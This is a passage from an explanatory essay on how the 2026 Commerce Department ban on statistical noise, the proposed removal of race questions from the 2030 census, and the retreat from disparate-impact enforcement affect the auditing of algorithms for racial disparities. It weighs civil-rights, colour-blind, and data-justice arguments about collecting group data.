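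Kenny and colleagues looked for such effects in *The Use of Differential Privacy for Census Data and Its Impact on Redistricting* (2021). They compared the original 2010 tables with versions processed by the Bureau's new privacy system. The system tended to undercount racially or politically mixed precincts. It made little difference to predictions of an individual's race from name and address, which remained accurate. This suggests that BISG still works with the noisy data, but also that the noise does little to stop strangers from guessing a person's race.

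In a second evaluation, published in 2024 with more data from the Bureau, Kenny and colleagues found that the raw noisy counts were too inaccurate to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people. The Bureau's adjustments reduced the error to about the level of swapping. Errors from either method were generally no larger than other errors in the census, but they could be substantial in places with few people. The older tables, protected by swapping, therefore also contained errors, although many users had treated them as an accurate baseline.

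For an audit of thousands of loan applicants, errors in individual blocks largely average out. They matter more when the finding is about particular blocks, as in the block-level part of the PredPol audit, which relied on 2010 counts that the Census Bureau had altered by swapping.

### The order of June 2026

Early tests of the new system alarmed many users of redistricting data. Republican officials in Alabama sued to stop it but later dropped the case, according to Connecticut Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). In 2025, America First Legal, co-founded by Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued to force the release of new 2020 results, although the state population totals contained no noise. A court ruled that the suit came too late, and the group refiled it.

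On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned the Bureau from adding noise to any statistical product, under Department Administrative Order 216-26. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) makes accurate and objective information a "primary objective" and ranks coarsening as the first choice for protecting privacy. The Bureau may suppress figures only as a last resort, when the law forbids coarsening or coarsening would substantially defeat the product's accuracy or usability. The Bureau still has a duty of confidentiality, because the order can't override the law.

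Agencies had previously chosen the method to suit each product (Mather, 2026). The order took effect immediately, without public comment. *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026) calls this unprecedented, to its author's knowledge.

The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) gives the official reason for the order, which is to address concerns that adding noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The Bureau counts swapping and synthetic data as noise, so the ban covers its older methods as well as differential privacy. It also accepts that coarsening and suppression can reduce detail, especially for small areas and groups.

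The order has some merit, because a rounded figure has a known maximum error, whereas a noisy one is occasionally far from the true value. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance* treats the balance between accuracy and confidentiality as a legitimate policy choice, provided that it rests on honest evidence about what the methods can achieve. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which the order also covers, had been about to add noise to some business statistics but switched to aggregation and rounding, which it says allows it to publish more data.

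Critics reply that removing noise doesn't produce exact figures. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that many experts argue agencies will have to withhold or merge more data to meet the same duty of confidentiality. *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026), a briefing from the Association of Public Data Users, adds that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding, and that even county figures may be hard to publish in places like Kansas, where 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 people. Some critics of the 2020 noise also oppose the order.

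Census Bureau officials confirmed at a statistics conference in August that the Bureau would stop publishing some datasets, according to notes described in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. One official said that small groups had always been the hardest to protect and were "hurt the most by disclosure avoidance". Advocacy groups and outside experts suspect that the change had a political aim, which Bureau representatives denied.

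Much of the dispute is about what "accurate" means. A figure for four merged blocks can be exactly right for the four together but badly wrong for each of them. This hardly matters for a congressional district, where fewer random errors would be a gain, but it does matter for a neighbourhood audit, so the critics have the better argument there.

### ACS releases since the order

The first major disruption was to the ACS. Its tables relied on methods such as swapping rather than the differential privacy system of the 2020 Census, but the order bans those methods too. On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) withdrew the release date for the 2025 one-year estimates while it looked for a way to comply. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations that use census data, protested to the Commerce Secretary a month later.

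The one-year estimates came out on 29 October, the first ACS release under the new policy (Census State Data Centers, 2026). They are of little help in judging the policy's effect on neighbourhood audits, because areas with fewer than 20,000 people appear only in the five-year estimates (FDLP, *Understanding American Community Survey Data*, 2026). The next five-year set, for 2021 to 2025, would normally have appeared in December, but on 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards a release in January 2027.

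The Bureau expects the ACS to comply fully with the order by 2029, so the January tables may not show its whole effect. It plans to publish a trial dataset in mid-2027 for the 2030 census. The questions that census will ask about race are undecided, as Hardy notes in *Counted* (2026).

### An audit of a small block

The block of 40 people in the earlier example has 4 Black and 36 white residents. An auditor wants to calculate its Black share and to run BISG on a resident whose surname is equally likely to belong to a Black or a white person. White Americans outnumber Black Americans by roughly five to one, so the correct odds that the resident is Black are 5 × 4/36, or a probability of 36%.

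| Protection | Published figures | Black share | BISG probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 40 | 10% | 36% |
| Noise of 2 people either way | 2 to 6 of 40 | 5% to 15% | 21% to 47% |
| Rounding to the nearest 5 | 5 of 40 | 12.5% | 42% |
| Suppression | Nothing | Unknown | None from this block |
| Merging with three other blocks | 64 of 160 | 40% | 77% |

The last row assumes that the three neighbouring blocks have 60 Black and 60 white residents between them. Rounding does fairly well in this case, better than noise of 2 people. Merging does worst, because an auditor with a 50% cut-off would now label the resident Black. If the office suppresses the block's figures, the auditor has to use those for a larger area, which has much the same effect as merging.

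Rounding causes bigger problems when counts are smaller. If the block had 2 Black residents instead of 4, the published count would be 0, and standard BISG would give everyone there a zero probability of being Black. Fully Bayesian BISG avoids the zero probability, but the rounded count still provides less information than the true count would.

Errors from rounding and from noise also add up differently. Suppose a police beat consists of 100 blocks with 2 Black residents each. Rounding turns every count into 0, so the beat appears to have no Black residents instead of 200. Independent noise at ε = 0.5 would mostly cancel out, and the total would typically be within about 30 of the true count. The office could avoid the problem by rounding the total for the whole beat, but it publishes totals for its own areas, which seldom match police beats or internet providers' networks.

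Larger areas also widen the range of disparities that fit the data, as in the example of the square town. An auditor who has to use merged figures may therefore be unable to rule out even an extreme disparity in either direction.

The order doesn't affect data that the Bureau has already published, so auditors can keep using the block counts and surname list from 2020, though these will become increasingly out of date. Researchers who need recent detail can apply to work with confidential records in a Federal Statistical Research Data Center. Outside researchers may still use noise to protect the results they produce there, because the Bureau doesn't treat their reports as its own publications. Getting special permission and working in a secure facility is feasible for a university team but much harder for a local newsroom or a small city council.

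## Whether governments should collect group data and auditors should use it

The ban on noise limits how much detail the Census Bureau can publish about race. In September 2026 the Bureau proposed going further by dropping race from the census altogether. People have argued for decades over whether a government should classify its citizens by race, and American officials must now decide within a couple of years whether the 2030 census will do so.

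### The proposed rule

The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), published on 10 September, would add two parts to the federal regulations. Part 60 covers who counts as a resident and where, and Part 70 covers demographic questions. The Bureau proposes each part independently, so it could adopt one without the other.

Part 70 would bar questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the short census form and any other questionnaire the Bureau uses to count the population. The census has never asked about sexual orientation, so in practice the ban would affect questions about race and ethnicity. Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026) reports that the ban would not cover the American Community Survey (ACS), which could still ask about both. In their comment on the rule, the Population Association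 of America and Association of Population Centers (2026), which represent demographers and their research centres, add that the Bureau could still take race and ethnicity from administrative records, and that it could protect privacy only by coarsening or suppressing figures.

The Bureau's main reason comes from the Constitution, which requires a census to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states. The Bureau argues that this count should be "colorblind" and free of questions about "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race". It also cites efficiency and the protection of the core data. According to danah boyd's *Today's Census News is a Big Deal* (2026), the government presents the change as a way to protect privacy too.

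The constitutional reason is weaker than it looks. Dividing up the seats doesn't require knowing anyone's race, but it doesn't require knowing their age, sex or whether they rent their home either, and the ban allows those questions. The demographers also doubt that efficiency is a good reason, because the census form is very short and people have shown they are willing to answer the race question.

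The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reports that the public originally had 33 days to respond, before the Bureau extended the deadline from 13 October to 2 November. People and organisations sent nearly 150,000 comments, and most opposed the rule. In the House of Representatives, 153 Democrats wrote against it and 45 Republicans wrote in support. Business users also objected. The Insights Association's *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026) warns that the change would "hobble" market research, which relies on census figures to make its surveys representative. The Bureau doesn't have to follow the majority of comments, and their number is a poor measure of public opinion because campaigns on one side can generate thousands of them.

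The Bureau had announced no final decision by early December. It must send Congress the topics for the 2030 census by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions by 1 April 2028, according to the campaign site Hands Off Our Census (2026). The law allows the government to revise both lists if new circumstances require it, so a future administration could in theory restore the question. But the Bureau has to test and prepare its forms well in advance, and boyd argues that nobody will be able to repair the census in 2029. A regulation is also harder to undo than the policy notices the Bureau has used until now, as the National Association of Counties' *Proposed Rule on the 2030 Census* (2026) points out about the residence criteria.

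### What auditors would lose, and when

If the 2030 census produced no counts by race, auditors would lose nothing immediately, because the 2020 tables would stay available. In 2031, they would miss the new counts by race that the Census Bureau would normally publish for every census block. The American Community Survey couldn't replace these counts, because the Bureau doesn't publish its data for areas smaller than block groups. The 2020 block counts would remain the newest until at least 2041.

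Suppose a block is 20% Black in 2020 and the share rises by one percentage point a year, reaching 35% in 2035. With a 2030 census, an auditor in 2035 would use 30%, which is 5 points too low. Without one, the auditor would still use 20%, which is 15 points too low. The auditor could switch to ACS figures for the surrounding block group, but those figures don't show differences between blocks within the group.

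The ACS would keep supplying racial shares for tracts, cities and the country, although these would become less reliable. As a sample survey, it depends on census-based population figures to correct for groups that respond less often. Imagine a city of 10,000 people in which 3,000 belong to group B and 7,000 to group A, and suppose that 3% of B and 5% of A end up in the sample:

| | Group B | Group A | B's estimated share |
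|---|---|---|---|
| Actual population | 3,000 | 7,000 | 30.0% |
| People in the sample | 90 | 350 | |
| Estimate with known group totals | 90 × 33.3 = 3,000 | 350 × 20 = 7,000 | 30.0% |
| Estimate with only the city total | 90 × 22.7 = 2,045 | 350 × 22.7 = 7,955 | 20.5% |

If group B makes up 24% of an algorithm's shortlist, it looks overrepresented against the last estimate of its share (24 / 20.5 = 1.17) but is underrepresented against its actual share (24 / 30 = 0.8). The real error would be smaller, because the Bureau could update the 2020 racial totals using records of births, deaths and migration, as it does between censuses now. But without a new count, it couldn't correct the errors that build up. The many other surveys that use census totals as a benchmark would have the same problem.

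Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) would deteriorate more slowly, because its location data would suffer as described but its surname list would take longer to go out of date. The Bureau published the 2010 list in 2016 and the 2020 list in 2026, so auditors probably wouldn't have received a 2030 list before about 2036. The ACS is too small to replace the surname list. It reaches roughly 1.5% of the population each year, so five years of answers would include only seven or eight people with a surname that 100 Americans share. If half of those people were Black, the estimate of that share would have a margin of error of about 36 percentage points either way.

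The Bureau could fill part of the gap with administrative records, for example by reusing the answers people gave in 2020. But children born since then and recent immigrants have no earlier answers to reuse. The demographers warn that other files often lack race or contain a label that a doctor, teacher or police officer chose. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, reports that the Bureau admits there is no comparably adequate substitute.

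Part 60 could also distort the totals. It would exclude foreign citizens without a green card (the permit for permanent residence) from the count that determines House seats. It would also count people where they lawfully spent the most days between 3 January and 1 April. Anand, Jarosz and Dick (2026) point out in *Why Seemingly Arcane Process Changes to the Decennial Census Would be Catastrophic* that this would count some northerners at their winter homes in the south. They also expect response rates to fall, including among citizens who live with immigrants. If local tables also left out the excluded residents, rates per resident would look too high, as they do after an undercount.

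### Employers' workforce reports

The federal government has also proposed ending the EEO-1 reports, a source of group data that auditors would lose much sooner. Since the 1960s, larger private employers have used these reports to tell the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, how many men and women of each race they employ in each broad type of job. The reports are annual, so the series would stop within a year of the change.

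The reports cover employees, not applicants, so they can't show whether a hiring algorithm rejects one group more often. They are useful for comparing an employer with others. If 4% of a company's managers are Black, and the figure for similar companies nearby is 12%, the EEOC has a reason to ask how the company chooses them. The ACS can supply a similar benchmark from the occupations people report, but it can't identify which companies differ from that benchmark.

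Ending the EEO-1 reports could also reduce the data available for internal audits, because many employers ask their staff about race largely to meet the reporting requirement. New York City's rules for auditing automated hiring tools, adopted in 2023, define racial and sex groups by the categories in the EEO-1 report. The city could write its own definitions, but employers would have less reason to collect the data in that form.

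### The argument for collection

Civil rights organisations defend the race question as a tool of enforcement. The ACLU argues that lawyers and officials need race data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, to draw fair electoral districts and to challenge landlords and lenders who discriminate. MALDEF (2026), a Latino legal organisation, needs reliable census data to investigate complaints about access to voting, bring lawsuits and win them. It argues that the proposed rule would make Latinos less visible. Their case depends on a more general argument:

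1. Disparities that nobody measures go uncorrected.
2. Census data measure disparities well enough.
3. The benefit of measuring them outweighs the risk of holding the data.
4. Someone will act on the result.
5. So governments should collect group data, and auditors should use it.

### The colour-blind objection

People who want a colour-blind state believe that a government should treat all citizens the same, as individuals. In their view, an official question about race encourages people to see themselves and others as members of racial groups, and gives officials the information they need to favour some groups over others. They would remedy discrimination by forbidding it, whoever the victim is. American supporters often cite Justice John Marshall Harlan's 1896 dissent from a decision that allowed racially segregated trains, in which he wrote that the Constitution is colour-blind. In 2003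 about 64% of California voters rejected a proposal to stop their state from classifying people by race in most of its work. France has no race question in its census, for related reasons.

A supporter of this view can reject the opening premise, because people can find and correct some unfairness without group data. An auditor can change the name on a job application to see whether an AI system's score changes. A public body can drop a criterion that doesn't predict anything useful, or choose people for inspection at random, as the Dutch student-grant agency did after its scandal.

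Changing names would not have revealed a problem with that agency's risk score, however, because the score did not use names. Defenders of the colour-blind view may answer that a rule applied equally to everyone is fair, even if it affects some groups more. The demographers reply that nobody can check a colour-blind policy for unequal effects without accurate data, which is true but will persuade only people who already think unequal effects matter.

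It is harder for the colour-blind view to explain how a court would recognise unequal treatment without the data. Rodrigo Partida, a Mexican American man convicted in Hidalgo County, Texas, argued that local officials had kept people like him off grand juries. The 1970 census put Mexican Americans at 79.1% of the county's population. Over 11 years, officials had summoned 870 people for grand jury service, and only 339 of them had Spanish surnames. The calculation in the Supreme Court's 1977 decision was roughly:

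Expected number = 870 × 0.791 = 688

Standard deviation = √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) = 12

Shortfall = (688 − 339) ÷ 12 = 29 standard deviations

A shortfall of even three standard deviations would rarely happen by chance. The Court accepted the figures as initial evidence of intentional discrimination, which the state then had to rebut and didn't. The evidence of unequal treatment, which the colour-blind view condemns, came from the census. An auditor could use the same calculation to test software that selects people for jury service.

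The opening premise is still too strong. It would be more accurate to say that unmeasured disparities are less likely to come to light and harder to correct. Journalists first exposed the Dutch disparity by asking lawyers about their clients, before anyone linked the official records. Measurement then made the disparity much harder to dispute and showed that staff decisions had contributed more to it than the risk score had.

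### Whether the data are good enough

Whether the second premise holds depends on the size of the disparity. If the 1970 census had missed 5% of the county's Mexican Americans and nobody else, their true share would have been 79.9% instead of 79.1%, which would have made no difference to the case. But the Hispanic undercount in 2020 could reverse the result for an image generator whose output is within a percentage point of the census share.

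A more serious objection is that the data are worst for some of the people who most need an audit. Census coverage is especially poor on American Indian reservations, and BISG mislabels about a third of Black voters. The civil rights organisations can answer that imperfect figures are still better than none, provided that auditors report the likely error. That answer works less well for inferred race than for counts, because follow-up surveys give some idea of the error in counts, while auditors may be unable to estimate the error in a disparity based on inferred race from their own data.

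Some conservatives also distrust the data because they worry that the racial categories proposed under President Biden could be skewed to support progressive politics, a concern quoted in Talking Points Memo. The choice of categories does affect what an audit can find, which is a reason to publish results under more than one definition. Dropping the census question wouldn't end the dispute, because the ACS would still have to use some set of categories.

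### How governments have misused population data

The third premise is the hardest to defend with historical evidence. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Census Bureau used the 1940 census to produce tables showing where people of Japanese ancestry lived. The army used these tables in planning the forced removal of about 120,000 people from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. The tables gave only totals, so a promise never to release anyone's individual answers would not have prevented this use.

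That promise didn't hold either. In 1942 Congress passed a war powers law that let the government obtain confidential census records. In a study published in 2007, Margo Anderson and William Seltzer found that in 1943 the Bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

Before Germany invaded in 1940, the Netherlands had thorough population registers that recorded religion. The occupiers also ordered Jews to register themselves and introduced identity cards that were very hard to forge. About three-quarters of the country's Jews died in the Holocaust, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians give several other reasons for that difference, including the form of the German administration and the lack of places to hide, so nobody can say how much the registers contributed. Members of the Dutch resistance thought the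 registers important enough to bomb the Amsterdam registry in 1943.

Defenders of collection point out that American law now protects census answers more strictly and that officials who disclose them can go to prison. But Congress could change that law again, and people fill in the form without knowing who will govern ten years later. Defenders also argue that a hostile government could work out most people's ethnicity from names and addresses anyway. This is partly true, but the best public tables for making such guesses come from the census itself. Leaving race out of the 2030 form would gradually make the guesses less accurate for both persecutors and auditors.

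Most of the features that make the data useful to auditors also make them dangerous. A full count by block improves BISG but also shows where a small minority lives. The ACS is much less useful for finding people, because it misses most households in any one year, but it can still show that Black residents of a city earn less than white ones. Someone who fears misuse could therefore reasonably support race questions in a survey and oppose them in the full census. That person would accept the scope of Part 70, though probably not its colour-blind reasoning.

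The same person might well be alarmed by the rest of the proposal. The Bureau asks for comments on adding a question about legal status, and would expect people's stated residence to agree with their tax records. MALDEF defends the question on race but opposes one on citizenship or immigration status because it would make the count of Latinos less complete. These positions are consistent because the government is deporting people over their immigration status, so answering that question carries a more immediate risk, while data on race have a longer record of use in civil rights cases. The benefits and risks have to be judged separately for each characteristic.

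Auditors who use published tables add little to the risk, because the government has already collected and released the data. They add more risk when they attach an inferred race to each customer, since that creates a new list that someone could steal or demand in court. They can reduce this risk by deleting the labels after calculating the disparity, or by letting a trusted body do the matching.

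### Who controls the data

Scholars of data justice, who study how data affects the distribution of power, ask who decides what to collect and who benefits. They argue that companies and governments can learn a great deal about poor and minority communities without giving those communities any say in how the information is used. In 2019, for example, contractors for Google reportedly offered homeless people in Atlanta $5 gift cards for scans of their faces. The scans were meant to reduce a disparity in the company's phones by helping them recognise darker skin, but the people who supplied them had little power to refuse and little to gain.

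Advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty hold that Indigenous peoples' right to govern themselves includes a right to govern data about themselves. Their CARE principles, published in 2019, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The Aboriginal sociologist Maggie Walter has criticised official statistics for describing Indigenous people almost entirely through disparity and disadvantage. An audit that reports only how badly an algorithm treats a tribe's members could reinforce that picture. Under the CARE principles, the tribe would help choose the audit's questions and see its results.

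This position is often closer to the civil rights one than it sounds. The Census Project notes that tribes and other Native American organisations sent many comments on the proposed rule. The National Congress of American Indians was among them. People can demand authority over the data and still want the government to collect it, because a community that disappears from official statistics may find it harder to show that it needs funding or protection.

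Community control also has problems. A tribal government can speak for its citizens, but most American Indians live away from reservations, and many people who identify as American Indian on the census aren't enrolled in a tribe. Black and Latino Americans have no elected body that could consent on their behalf. Representatives who can block an audit may block one that some members of their community want. A right to be consulted and to receive the results avoids this, though it gives communities less power than many advocates want.

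### Whether anyone acts on a finding

Whether the last premise holds depends partly on the law. An audit usually finds a difference in rates, so its legal consequences depend heavily on whether anyone can bring a disparate-impact claim. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority and to start removing disparate impact from their regulations. He argued that disparate-impact liability pushes employers and others to take race into account to avoid lawsuits, which conflicts with equal treatment.

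Later decisions have left the law looking very different from one field to another:

| Field | Federal agencies | Who can still bring a disparate-impact claim |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The EEOC decided in 2025 to close such cases | Workers and job applicants, under federal law |
| Housing and mortgages | Low priority since April 2025 | Applicants and housing groups, under the Fair Housing Act |
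| Car loans, credit cards and other credit | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's new rule, in force since July 2026, excludes it | Mainly people and officials in states with their own laws |
| Bodies that receive federal funds | The Justice Department removed it from its rules in December 2025 | Almost nobody in federal court, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2001 |
| Broadband | A court struck down the rule in May 2026 | Nobody under that rule |

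An agency can abandon its own regulation or stop bringing cases, but it can't repeal a law. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it. Private plaintiffs are now bringing disparate impact claims over AI systems. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed job applicants aged 40 and over to pursue a joint claim that Workday's screening software disadvantaged them because of their age.

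States have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that also cover automated decision tools. A lender whose car loans cost Black borrowers more might have to justify its pricing under state law while federal regulators ignore the disparity. If the audit prompts a review of the files and reviewers find that staff deliberately charged Black borrowers more, that is disparate treatment, and federal law still applies in every state.

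Data-justice critics add that organisations often publish a disparity and then do nothing, so measuring becomes a substitute for change. The record is mixed. The US tax agency reduced the tax audits that fell most heavily on Black taxpayers, and the Dutch government set aside €61 million for students. Both were public bodies under pressure from their own governments or watchdogs. However, no federal enforcement followed the audit of internet offers.

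As federal enforcement retreats, journalists, researchers and state officials will probably do more of the auditing. A lender that expects no questions from its regulator has less reason to test its models, and a written record of a disparity could help someone who sues it under state law. These outside auditors usually can't ask a company's customers about their race, so they depend on public census tables more than the company would.
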